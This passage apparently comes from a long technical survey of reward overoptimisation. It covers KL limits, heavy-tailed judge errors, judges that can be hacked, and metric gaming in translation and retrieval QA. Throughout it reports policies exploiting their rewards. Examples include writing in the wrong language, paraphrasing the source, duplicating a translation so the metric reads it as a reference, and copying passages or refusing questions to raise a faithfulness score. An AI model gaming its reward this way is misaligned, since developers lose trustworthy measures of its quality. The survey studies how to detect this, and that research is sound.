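KL divergence is a useful measure of how far a model has been optimised only within one method. Both the rise and the fall in quality took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-$n$, so a safe limit for one can't be used for the other. Adding a KL penalty did not improve quality at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping early, although the researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

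### More data, and a slightly higher peak

A reward model learns from a limited number of human or artificial comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues worked out how that number limits the achievable gain. In their model, the qualities of possible outputs are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under a KL limit of $K$, and with $M$ comparisons to learn from, the gain in quality is at most about

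$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given output is relevant to the prompt at hand.

The first term arises because picking the best of $n$ normal draws gives a gain of roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$ at a KL divergence of roughly $\log n$, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. The second arises because the judge learns only about the outputs in the comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, the policy is selecting among differences the judge has no information about.

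The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As predicted, the best achievable gold score rose with the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, with noiseless labels and best-of-$n$ sampling, this form explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 99.0% for plain $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. When the labels were noisy, plain $\log M$ fit that proxy's results slightly better than the square root did. Returns diminish quickly under either form. If $p$ were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical ceiling by only about 40%.

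This suggests that developers should increase the KL limit with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, though. They selected or reweighted existing outputs, and left tests with policy training and human preferences to future work. It is also unclear what $M$ would be for a prompted language model, which never learned from a set of comparisons made for the task.

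### When a KL penalty gives no protection

A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy close to the starting model can't do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. A quantity $X$ is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ increases, or formally if $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$.

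The failure comes from a policy that nearly always copies the starting model but very occasionally writes something with an enormous score. Suppose the starting model's scores have a heavy tail, so that it produces an output scoring above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy that does so with probability $10/t$ raises the average score by at least 10. It produces such an output 1% of the time at $t = 1{,}000$, for a KL divergence of about 0.15, and once in 10,000 outputs at $t = 100{,}000$, for a KL divergence of about 0.002. The average score can therefore rise by any amount while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. True quality stays about the same because nearly all the outputs are unchanged.

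The trick doesn't work with an exponential tail, $e^{-t}$, where the same gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 at either value of $t$.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the judge's error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit. This result can fail when error and quality are not independent. In one of their counterexamples, only outputs of ordinary quality receive erroneous scores, and these errors are light-tailed and average zero. Very strong selection then picks ordinary outputs with large positive errors over excellent outputs with accurate scores.

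The heavy-tail result needs no independence assumption, but it shows only that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist. Training might never find them. A score with a maximum, such as a rubric grade between 0 and 1, can't have these heavy-tailed errors, so the danger applies mainly to unbounded scores, including the raw output of a learned reward model.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. If a policy used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be 13.35 and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. The reversals that Gao and colleagues saw therefore probably have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality were not independent. Outputs that a judge greatly overrates may also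 tend to be bad.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) likewise proves that the tail of the discrepancy between the score and what it measures decides whether excessive optimisation is useless or harmful. Developers would have to estimate that tail from outputs that hardly ever occur before training.

### Tests with language-model judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) applied the curve for reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. With win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality, the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

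It has fared less well when a prompted language model supplies the reward. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on school mathematics problems. Wang gave the judge each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and used the judge's confidence that the final answer was right as the reward. Because the problems have known answers, Wang could measure true accuracy throughout training.

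The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's results on held-out problems. Onset is the step by which the judge had lost 30% of its initial ability to reject wrong answers.

| Judge | Answers accepted, step 0 → 150 | Answers correct, step 0 → 150 | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 |
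| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 13 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 17 |

Accuracy never showed the clear initial rise that the curves predict. Across twelve pairings of judge and policy, including a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, no average gain exceeded 4 percentage points at any checkpoint. The judges accepted some wrong answers from the start, and training made such answers more common. Most were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. One was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

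The training recipe partly explains the missing rise. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained 5.4 points but the smaller one showed no detectable improvement, so the 0.5-billion-parameter policy may have had little to gain in 150 steps under any reward. The experiments also used small models on one task, with two to four runs per pairing and no KL penalty. They show that a run can skip the improving phase, but not how often larger runs do.

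Within each family, the larger judge degraded less during training, consistent with the earlier finding on reward models. But size alone doesn't predict how much a judge will degrade. Training eliminated 37% of the Qwen 7B judge's initial ability to reject wrong answers, 67% of the Llama 8B judge's and 85% of the OLMo 7B judge's.

### The constants for a new judge

To stop training at the peak, a developer would need $a$ and $b$ for the judge, policy, prompts and algorithm in use. Fitting them requires measuring true quality at several distances from the starting model. Measurements from the early rise alone constrain $b$ poorly, and a small error in $b$ moves the predicted peak a long way. With reliable measurements on both sides of the peak, the developer would already have found it and would not need the prediction.

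Testing the judge before training would take less compute, and Wang tried to predict the outcome from how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones in the starting policy's outputs. Judges that did this better generally failed less. But the Qwen 3B and Llama 8B judges were almost equally good at it, and their losses were 82% and 67%.

Wang then screened eight other predictors and chose one that had tracked the results of the first eight pairings more closely. He fixed the prediction formula before testing it on three new judges. Its average error was 19 percentage points, twice that of the simple separation measure. The test was inconclusive because it used only three judges, which a random guess would put in the right order one time in six.

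## What can reference-based and reference-free metrics each reveal?

BLEURT exposed the failed readability run because it compared each output with a reference, which the readability formula didn't use. The problems a second score can expose depend first on which texts it uses. A translation metric can use the source, the translation and the reference. It can't detect a bad reference without using the source, and if it doesn't use a reference, it has to infer the intended meaning from the source alone.

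### How the scores work

BLEU, which dates from 2002, counts shared word sequences. For each length $n$ from one to four words, it takes $p_n$, the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. If the translation has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The first factor penalises translations shorter than the reference, because a model could otherwise score well by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference. Papers usually report the result multiplied by 100.

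chrF does something similar with sequences of up to six characters. It combines the share of the translation's sequences that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. A wrong word ending costs less under chrF than under BLEU, which treats "translated" and "translates" as two unrelated words. Neither metric uses the source or recognises synonyms, and a long translation that drops the word "not" loses very little on either.

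COMET, like BLEURT, was trained on human ratings, but it also takes the source text as input. A multilingual language model turns the source, the translation and the reference each into a vector, and a small network predicts a human rating from the vectors. Both metrics can recognise a paraphrase. Their weaknesses are harder to list than BLEU's because no one wrote down the rule they follow, and they are dependable only on text that resembles the translations they were trained on.

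COMETKiwi and MetricX-QE are reference-free versions of COMET and MetricX. MetricX-QE predicts an error score, so lower is better. Both metrics estimate quality from only the source and the translation, so they can score a translation of any text, including the many that have no reference. But if a metric hasn't learned the correct translation of a name or technical term, it has no reference to check the term against.

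Most language-model judges also work without a reference. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) turns a language model into a judge that returns probabilities, corrects its preference for options in certain positions, and calibrates it with about a hundred labelled examples. On 1,758 training problems that the starting model mostly failed, this reference-free reward improved the policy, but by less than a reward based on an answer key.

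### Two sentences and their scores

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, trained a translation policy, SRAT, to determine when to look something up. One of their test sentences is a Chinese idiom that literally means "Don't pour oil on the fire". The reference translation is "Don't fight fire with fire", which is different advice. SRAT's direct translation was "Don't add fuel to the fire." A version forced to look up every sentence produced "Don't make it worse."

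The first translation is better because it keeps both the meaning and the image. BLEU can favour either translation, depending on whether the full stop counts as a separate word.

| | "Don't add fuel to the fire." | "Don't make it worse." |
|---|---|---|
| Single words found in the reference | 3 of 7 | 2 of 5 |
| Two-word sequences found | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| Three-word sequences found | 0 of 5 | 0 of 3 |
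| Four-word sequences found | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Length factor | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| BLEU, full stop separate | 14.5 | 10.4 |
| BLEU, full stop attached to the last word | 9.7 | 12.4 |

(The four shares multiply together, so a single zero would make the score zero. The calculation uses a common smoothing rule, which replaces the first zero out of $n$ sequences with $1/2n$, the next with $1/4n$, and so on.)

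Li and colleagues report that BLEU slightly favoured "Don't make it worse", as in the last row. The better translation gets credit for the word "fire" only because the faulty reference contains it.

A reference-free judge scored the translations in a second example. The English source explains that a *jōseki* in the board game Go is a studied sequence of moves with a balanced result. A rival system, fine-tuned on human translations, reproduced most of the reference's Chinese wording but got the term for *jōseki* wrong. SRAT used the right term and phrased the rest differently from the reference.

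| Translation | BLEU | Reference-free judge (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's wording, wrong term | 68.6 | 0.68 |
| Different wording, right term | 42.9 | 0.97 |

The sentence is a definition, so the wrong term makes it wrong, but the term has little effect on the BLEU score because it is only a small part of the text. The judge could distinguish the right term from the wrong one only because its training happened to cover the Chinese term.

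BLEU was designed for whole test sets, where accidents like the one with "fire" partly cancel out, but they won't if training pushes all the outputs in the same direction, for example towards freer wording.

### Good references, bad scores

Even when the reference is correct, an optimiser can exploit the way a metric compares it with the output. In 2023, Yan and colleagues trained translation models against BLEURT and found "universal translations", absurd outputs that BLEURT scored highly whatever the source. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, cite this as a warning against evaluating a model with the metric used to train it. BLEURT compared each output with a proper reference, but it is a learned function of the two texts, and training had found a text that it scores highly against almost any reference. A plain overlap count would have exposed the problem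 immediately, since one fixed sentence shares few word sequences with a thousand different references.

Models can also exploit overlap rules. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a question-answering system with a trained component that chose among candidate answers. The rule that labelled its training examples counted an answer as correct if the reference name appeared anywhere in it, so the component learned to prefer long answers that listed several names. When the researchers switched to a stricter rule, the system's score on one benchmark fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of simpler systems moved by only a few points. Answer length alone would have revealed the problem, since 435 of the answers counted as correct were longer than six words, compared with 32 for a plain system.

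### When a fall in BLEU is a false alarm

A drop in a reference-based score doesn't necessarily mean that quality dropped. A sentence usually has many good translations but only one reference, which may be stiffly literal. A policy that learns to write more naturally can therefore match the reference less closely as it improves.

Li and colleagues offer this explanation for their own results. They fine-tuned SRAT on selected translations, then trained it with GRPO. Half of the quality reward came from COMET and half from a language-model judge, which used no reference on the benchmark shown here. They subtracted small penalties for malformed or overlong output. The last column is a language model's error count under MQM, a scheme in which evaluators mark and weight individual mistakes, so values closer to zero are better.

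| English to Chinese | BLEU | COMET | Reference-free judge | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.74 | 0.867 | 0.856 | −11.27 |
| Rival, supervised training only | 55.42 | 0.880 | 0.920 | −5.40 |
| SRAT before reinforcement training | 55.34 | 0.875 | 0.918 | −5.45 |
| SRAT after reinforcement training | 52.37 | 0.888 | 0.939 | −4.58 |

Reinforcement training raised both parts of the reward but lowered BLEU by three points. Li and colleagues say this is to be expected because the reward did not include BLEU, supervised training pulls a model towards the wording of references, and BLEU can undervalue valid paraphrases. They also cite earlier research in which people preferred translations that had lower BLEU scores than literal ones.

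All of that is plausible, but the developers of a failing run could offer the same defence. The table can't show whether it is right either, because COMET and the reference-free judge were the reward, and the MQM scores came from the same language model that served as the judge in evaluation.

Scores that were not part of the reward provide better evidence. Li and colleagues had two other language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek 3.2, re-evaluate all the systems on one translation direction from each of two benchmarks. SRAT came first on every measure. Then 20 native Chinese speakers marked errors in translations of 32 English sentences without knowing which system produced them. SRAT averaged −1.94, the supervised rival −3.56 and the starting model −6.32.

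So the fall in BLEU was probably a false alarm, at least from English to Chinese. But the human test was small and left out the version of SRAT from just before reinforcement training. The evidence that reinforcement training improved the translations therefore depends on a comparison with the rival, whose automatic scores were nearly the same as that version's.

### When related metrics rise together

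If the reward is COMET, a natural precaution is to evaluate with another metric. Pombal and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They call it "metric interference" when a metric helps shape a system's output and the same or a related metric then evaluates it. They studied two ways this happens.

In the first, a metric selects the training data. Pombal and colleagues drew four sets of 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, one at random and the others by taking the top-scoring examples according to COMETKiwi, MetricX-QE or xCOMET-QE (another relative of COMET). They trained a Gemma model with about 2 billion parameters on each set and tested translation from English to Chinese. Most metrics scored the models trained on filtered data above the one trained on random data. But each of the three filtering metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected.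 The reference-based versions of MetricX and xCOMET also gave their highest scores to the models trained on data selected by their reference-free counterparts, so adding a reference to the evaluation did not remove the bias.

In the second, a metric selects the output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding samples several candidate translations, here 20, and uses the chosen metric to score each one against the others, which stand in for references. It keeps the candidate that agrees best with the rest. The baseline is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at each step and uses no metric. The table gives results for Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters.

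| Candidate chosen by | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | COMETKiwi | MetricX error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 81.08 | 1.43 |
| COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations by COMET score raised COMET by more than a point and also improved COMETKiwi and MetricX, but chrF and BLEU fell by about four points. These averages can't show whether the translations were better or the learned metrics shared a bias, so the researchers examined individual sentences.

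The baseline for comparison was a genuine improvement, the step from the 7-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Tower model, both with greedy decoding. For that step, chrF and COMET moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. When the improvement came from selection by COMET, they did so on about 63%, and on roughly a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. If COMET had not also been used for selection, a gain of that size would correspond to people preferring the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time.

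Choosing candidates by BLEURT distorted COMET's scores in a similar but weaker way, even though COMET played no part in the choice. The two metrics' scores correlate at 0.75, which Pombal and colleagues attribute to similar architectures and training data. They found the same kind of distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from the 2024 WMT conference. The large Tower model with selection by COMET had come first there in all 11 language pairs according to automatic metrics, but not according to human evaluators.

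Language-model judges did no better. For Chinese-to-English translation, Pombal and colleagues used each of two judge models, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose among candidate translations. With either model choosing, both judges scored the chosen translations better than those from greedy decoding, while chrF and COMET scores fell. A developer who trained with one judge and checked with the other would have seen both judges' scores improve.

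Their proposed correction, MintAdjust, relies on the fact that interference changes the usual relation between metrics. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) learns to predict COMET from four other metrics, using translations that COMET had no part in producing. Its prediction then replaces the actual COMET score of the system under suspicion. To test this, the researchers measured how well each score matched human preferences between pairs of systems, accounting for how confident those preferences were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

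| Score used to rank the systems | All pairs | High-quality systems only |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET (the interfering metric) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

On all pairs, MintAdjust scored 0.0001 higher than the metric it was meant to correct. Its gain among strong systems was larger but still modest. Its all-pairs score rose to 0.8512 when its inputs were only reference-based metrics, which suggests that the choice of inputs matters more than the method. No other single metric in the table ranked the systems as well as COMET, the interfering metric. MetricX and COMETKiwi may be less biased in this case, but they are not more accurate overall, and chrF, which differs most from COMET, is much worse at ranking strong systems.

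Pombal and colleagues did not test reinforcement training. They expect interference to be weaker when a metric influences the model's weights than when it is used to pick outputs directly. That may hold for data filtering, which applies the metric once, but reinforcement training applies it at every step, so their filtering results could understate the interference there. The idea behind MintAdjust is easy to apply to reinforcement training. The starting policy's outputs are free of interference from the new reward, so a developer could use them to learn how to predict the proxy score from other metrics, then check during training whether the actual score rises above the prediction.

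### Faithful copies and missing scores

The division of labour between the two kinds of metric is especially clear in retrieval-based question answering, where a model receives passages and answers from them. A common reference-free score is faithfulness. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the version from a toolkit named RAGAS: a language model splits the answer into separate claims, checks each one against the passages, and returns

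$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{number of claims that the passages support}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}.$$

The formula doesn't measure whether the answer addresses the question. A sentence copied from a passage is always supported, so copying is the safest way to get a perfect score.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows policies learning to raise a faithfulness score by copying. When GRPO used sentence-level faithfulness as the reward, the score reached 98.9 out of 100 and copying nearly doubled. Exact match, which checks for the reference answers, fell from 45.5 to 27.6. Someone relying on the faithfulness score alone would have missed that the policy lost well over a third of its accuracy.

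Penalties limited copying but left the policy other ways to get a high score. A KL penalty kept copying at the starting model's level, but refusals more than doubled, and the remaining answers became shorter and less informative. A penalty on copying made the policy decline most questions. A falling copy rate on its own would therefore have looked like success. Counting the supported sentences that the policy wrote itself is more informative, because copying, refusing and writing less don't raise that count.

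Reference-based scores can be high even when an answer contains invented details. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) points out that under exact match or word overlap, an answer earns most of the reward by containing the right phrase and loses little for invented dates or relations around it. A faithfulness metric would detect those inventions, while accuracy against a reference detects copied passages that don't answer the question.

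Faithfulness also produces false alarms. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which tests models on questions their documents only partly cover, RAGAS counted the sentence "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. A policy that learns to admit when it lacks information can therefore lose points for doing so.

A bare refusal may contain no claims, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. Scores also go missing when the software can't read the judge's reply, or when the policy's output is too garbled to grade. Evaluation code that silently skips these cases can make a falling average look like a rising one. For example, if 95 of 100 answers get a score early in a run, with an average of 0.80, and only 60 do later, with an average of 0.90, the reported average rises by 0.10. If missing scores are counted as zero, the average falls from 0.76 to 0.54.

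A score of zero is too harsh for a justified refusal, so neither average is right by itself. But the rise in unscored answers from 5 to 40 is a warning sign however the code treats them, and it is easy to plot. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation toolkit, treats an unreadable verdict from a judge as an error instead of dropping it. *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains models to manage long documents, withholds the whole reward if software can't extract an answer and a stated confidence from the output, so the model has no incentive to produce ungradable text.

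### Errors that do not move together

Whether a second metric is informative depends on how its errors relate to those of the reward. To see how, add a second metric, $S_2 = Q + Z_2$, to the earlier calculation for a noisy judge, whose score is now $S_1 = Q + Z_1$. Quality $Q$ and both errors have a standard deviation of 1. The errors are again independent of quality, but they have a correlation $\rho$ with each other. As before, only 1 point of a 2-point lead on $S_1$ is real. The expected lead on the second metric is

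$$E[S_2 \mid S_1 = 2] = 2 \times \frac{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Cov}(Z_1, Z_2)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(Z_1)} = 1 + \rho.$$

If the errors are independent, the second metric shows the true gain of 1. With an error correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, it shows a gain of 1.5. With $\rho = 1$, it shows the same gain of 2 as the proxy, so it adds no information.

If $\rho$ is zero, the covariance is zero however large the second metric's error is. A crude metric with independent errors therefore still gives the right gain on average, though it needs more outputs for a steady reading. A more accurate metric that shares the reward's errors overestimates the gain no matter how many outputs it scores.

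The same formula explains false alarms. If the reward overrates free wording and BLEU underrates it, their errors are negatively correlated. If BLEU's error has a standard deviation of 3 and $\rho$ is −0.5, the covariance is −1.5, and the expected change in BLEU is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, even though quality has risen by a full point.

Estimating $\rho$ requires human labels to check whether the two metrics are wrong on the same outputs. Agreement between their scores is not enough, because scores also agree when both metrics track quality. In the example above, the two scores would correlate at 0.5 even if their errors were independent.

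*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a check on models that turn structured data into sentences. Two language-model judges, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, looked for unfaithful statements in outputs that people had also annotated. For T5-Large, an older model whose failures usually garble the whole output, each judge caught 11 of the 14 cases that the annotators had marked. The judges' false alarms differed, as one would hope of independent judges. But of the nine cases that the annotators marked in the output of Nemotron-3-Ultra, a prompted language model whose mistakes tend to be confined to one point, one judge caught one and the other caught none. If both judges rate such an output as faithful, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is.

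## How does divergence show itself in machine translation?

A policy trained against a quality-estimation model can fail so badly that a short script could detect the failure. He et al. (2024) reported an early case in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, where the reward rose while the translations got worse. They kept the quality-estimation model as the reward and added hand-written rules to penalise outputs that exploited it. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang et al. (2026) saw several of the same failures in newer models and measured how common some of them became.

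### What a quality-estimation model lets through

Liu and colleagues wanted to improve translation for languages with few human translations to learn from. They trained on text in one language only, with no reference translations, so they used MetricX in its reference-free mode. They expressed its score on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. The outputs below all scored well.

| Requested translation | Output | MetricX score |
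|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | A Korean translation | −2.36 |
| English to Spanish | A Portuguese translation | −1.85 |
| English to Spanish | A Spanish translation with an invented sentence about antibiotics | −3.11 |
| English to Chinese | An English paraphrase of the source | −0.66 |
| French to German | A French paraphrase of the source | −0.37 |

The two outputs with the best scores translated nothing. MetricX receives the source and the output but not the requested language, so it cannot detect that Portuguese is the wrong language when the meaning is right. A paraphrase in the source language also keeps the meaning, and is easier to write than a translation. According to Liu and colleagues, a copy of the source gets a perfect score.

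One small policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, learned a stranger exploit. It wrote a translation, then a label meaning "Chinese translation", then the same translation again. MetricX can work with or without a reference, and any reference follows the translation in its input. MetricX therefore seems to have treated the second copy as a reference, which the first copy matched perfectly. The policy did this in 100% of its outputs, but larger models did not.

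The larger models failed in other ways. When Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, on the MetricX score alone, the share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. This was worse than in the readability runs, despite a KL penalty. The training data may have contributed, because the researchers selected language pairs that the models translated poorly. For those pairs, the models could probably produce good text in another language much more easily than in the right one.

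### Closing the gaps one at a time

Their method, WALAR, adds two checks to the reward. A language detector, GlotLID, first identifies the output's language. If it is not the requested one, the output gets −25, the worst possible MetricX score. Otherwise the reward is

$$r = \text{MetricX} + 20F, \qquad F = \frac{2a}{m + n},$$

where $m$ is the number of words in the source, $n$ is the number in the translation, and $a$ is the number of aligned pairs, meaning a source word and a translated word with similar meanings in context. (The paper defines $F$ as the harmonic mean of $a/n$ and $a/m$, which comes to the same thing.) To find the pairs, a multilingual model turns each word into a vector, and two words align if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions.

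Suppose a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with nine aligned pairs, so $F$ is 0.90. Adding eight invented words that align with nothing would lower $F$ to 18/28, or 0.64. Leaving out half the sentence, with all five remaining words aligned, would lower it to 10/15, or 0.67. Either error lowers the reward by about 5 points, which is more than the difference between any two rows in the table above.

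Word alignment also fails to penalize copying, since a source word copied into the translation aligns very well with itself. GlotLID alone did not reliably detect such mixed-language text. Liu and colleagues therefore used a second tool, MaskLID, to remove the foreign words before computing $F$.

The next table shows what each part contributed. spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, which makes it usable across many writing systems. The xCOMET scores use references, and any output in the wrong language gets the minimum score. Both columns average the results for translation out of seven representative languages.

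| LLaMAX trained with | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| Human references | 0.00% | 62.0 | | |

With only the language check added, the trained model scored five points higher than the starting model on xCOMET but more than three points lower on spBLEU. Its xCOMET score was also slightly above that of full WALAR. A developer who trusted xCOMET, a learned metric, would have stopped there and called the run a success. The gap between the two metrics again reflects the bias that related metrics share, which neither the references nor the penalty for wrong languages removed.

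Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in spBLEU to translations that add material. They may be right, but the average lengths aren't enough to tell. After training, outputs averaged 79.1 tokens, shorter than the starting model's 83.0, even though the starting model had the higher spBLEU. A few very long outputs could have raised the starting model's average while most of its translations were a sensible length. Comparing the length of each translation with that of its source would show whether that happened.

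The same conflict arose when they chose the weight on word alignment. On the validation set, raising it from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but worsened MetricX from −4.38 to −5.27. At 25, every metric got worse. They selected 20 using spBLEU, partly because training had optimised directly for a neural metric and could have inflated its scores. Selecting by MetricX would have led them to drop word alignment.

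### Other rewards and what checked them

In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained 600-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model, on the average of two scores. COMETKiwi estimated quality, and LaBSE, which places sentences from different languages in one vector space, measured how close the translation's meaning was to the source's. They included LaBSE to stop the policy from drifting towards fluent but unfaithful text.

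Before training, the reward was tested on sets of six candidate translations whose quality order was known, with 50 source sentences per language. For Yoruba, COMETKiwi's correlation with the quality rank was −0.81, compared with −0.94 for LaBSE (closer to −1 is better, since rank 1 is the best translation). This test needs very few resources and can show which languages a reward is weak in.

After training, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues scored the policies' translations against references with chrF++ (chrF with word sequences added), COMET and BERTScore. chrF++ rose for all 13 languages, by up to 5.03 points. For Yoruba, the larger model's chrF++ rose by only 0.12 and its COMET fell by 0.006, which they take as a sign of reward hacking. COMET is related to COMETKiwi and so would tend to rise with the reward, which makes a fall more informative than a rise. But the fall is tiny, and supervised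 training on human Yoruba translations lowered the smaller model's COMET by more (0.022) while raising its chrF++ by 1.56, so COMET may just be unreliable for Yoruba.

In *DeepTrans* (2026), Wang, Meng and Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate English literature into Chinese. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scored each translation from 0 to 100 without a reference translation, and also graded the reasoning the Qwen model wrote before translating. The held-out evaluators were COMETKiwi and GPT-4o, although one of the GPT-4o tests used the same prompt as the reward.

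Over 600 training steps, the reward and GPT-4o's scores generally rose, while COMETKiwi dropped sharply and then recovered to about its starting level. The researchers read translations from step 300 and found that the policy had adopted the style of classical Chinese literature, with expressions uncommon in modern Chinese. They consider this a bias of the judge, because the style doesn't suit every book and they wanted text that native readers absorb easily. GPT-4o still rated these translations above those from before reinforcement training, so a second language-model judge would not have revealed the problem.

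The scoring scale affected whether the policy recovered. The policy stopped using the classical style when DeepSeek-V3 scored on a 100-point or 5-point scale, but on a 3-point scale the style became stronger and COMETKiwi scores stayed low. Wang, Meng and Zhou suggest that small improvements go unrewarded on a coarse scale. This is likely with GRPO, since the policy learns nothing from a group of outputs with identical scores.

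A policy can also act as its own judge, which is called self-rewarding. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026) used this as a baseline in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, when training Mistral and Llama models to translate from English into Japanese, Chinese and German. They kept COMET for evaluation and gave zero reward to any output with text in the wrong language. With their best judging prompt, the average COMET score rose from 0.616 to 0.714 (or 0.707, as they report elsewhere). With a different published judging prompt, it fell to 0.465, far below the untrained models. COMET alone can't show whether the policies learned to exploit the second prompt or just learned from unreliable grades. Either way, the language rule didn't prevent the damage.

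Training with random numbers as the reward also raised COMET, to 0.638, so a gain of 0.02 after training is no evidence that a judge is measuring quality. The paper's own method rewards each output for its average BLEURT similarity to the other outputs for the same source. It reached a COMET score of 0.719, or 0.748 with Dr. GRPO. Because the reward uses BLEURT, COMET is a better check than BLEURT would be, but the two are related enough that some of the gain could be shared bias.

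*Better Literary Translation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on about 180,000 pairs of literary translations and added BLEU to its score. A language-model pipeline wrote the references for BLEU. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the resulting policies on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Weight on learned reward | Weight on BLEU | Claude score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement training | | 65.74 |
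| 1 | 0 | 64.48 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 66.10 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 67.25 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 66.80 |
| 0 | 1 | 65.49 |

The policy ended up slightly worse than it started when trained on either BLEU or the learned reward alone. Training on the two combined improved it, perhaps because text that exploits a flaw in the reward model tends to match the reference less well. BLEU has considerable influence even at a weight of 0.05, because it runs from 0 to 100 and its part of the reward can therefore range over 5 points, while the learned reward usually lies between −3 and 3.

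The reward model was right on 96% of held-out pairs with the widest quality gaps, but only about 68% of those with the narrowest. As a policy's outputs become more alike, reinforcement training depends more on these close comparisons.

Lin and colleagues compared four language-model judges and used no human raters. The judges agreed on 88.9% of system rankings. In one disagreement, DeepSeek V3.1 scored DeepTrans above the far larger Kimi K2 (88.07 to 87.19), while Claude Opus 4.5 scored it well below (61.15 to 71.70). The other two judges also preferred Kimi K2. Since DeepTrans was trained against DeepSeek-V3, it may have learned features that the newer DeepSeek model also rewards. But DeepSeek V3.1 also ranked both of Lin and colleagues' models above Kimi K2, and neither was trained against a DeepSeek judge, so it may simply score specialised literary translators higher.

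### Cheap checks

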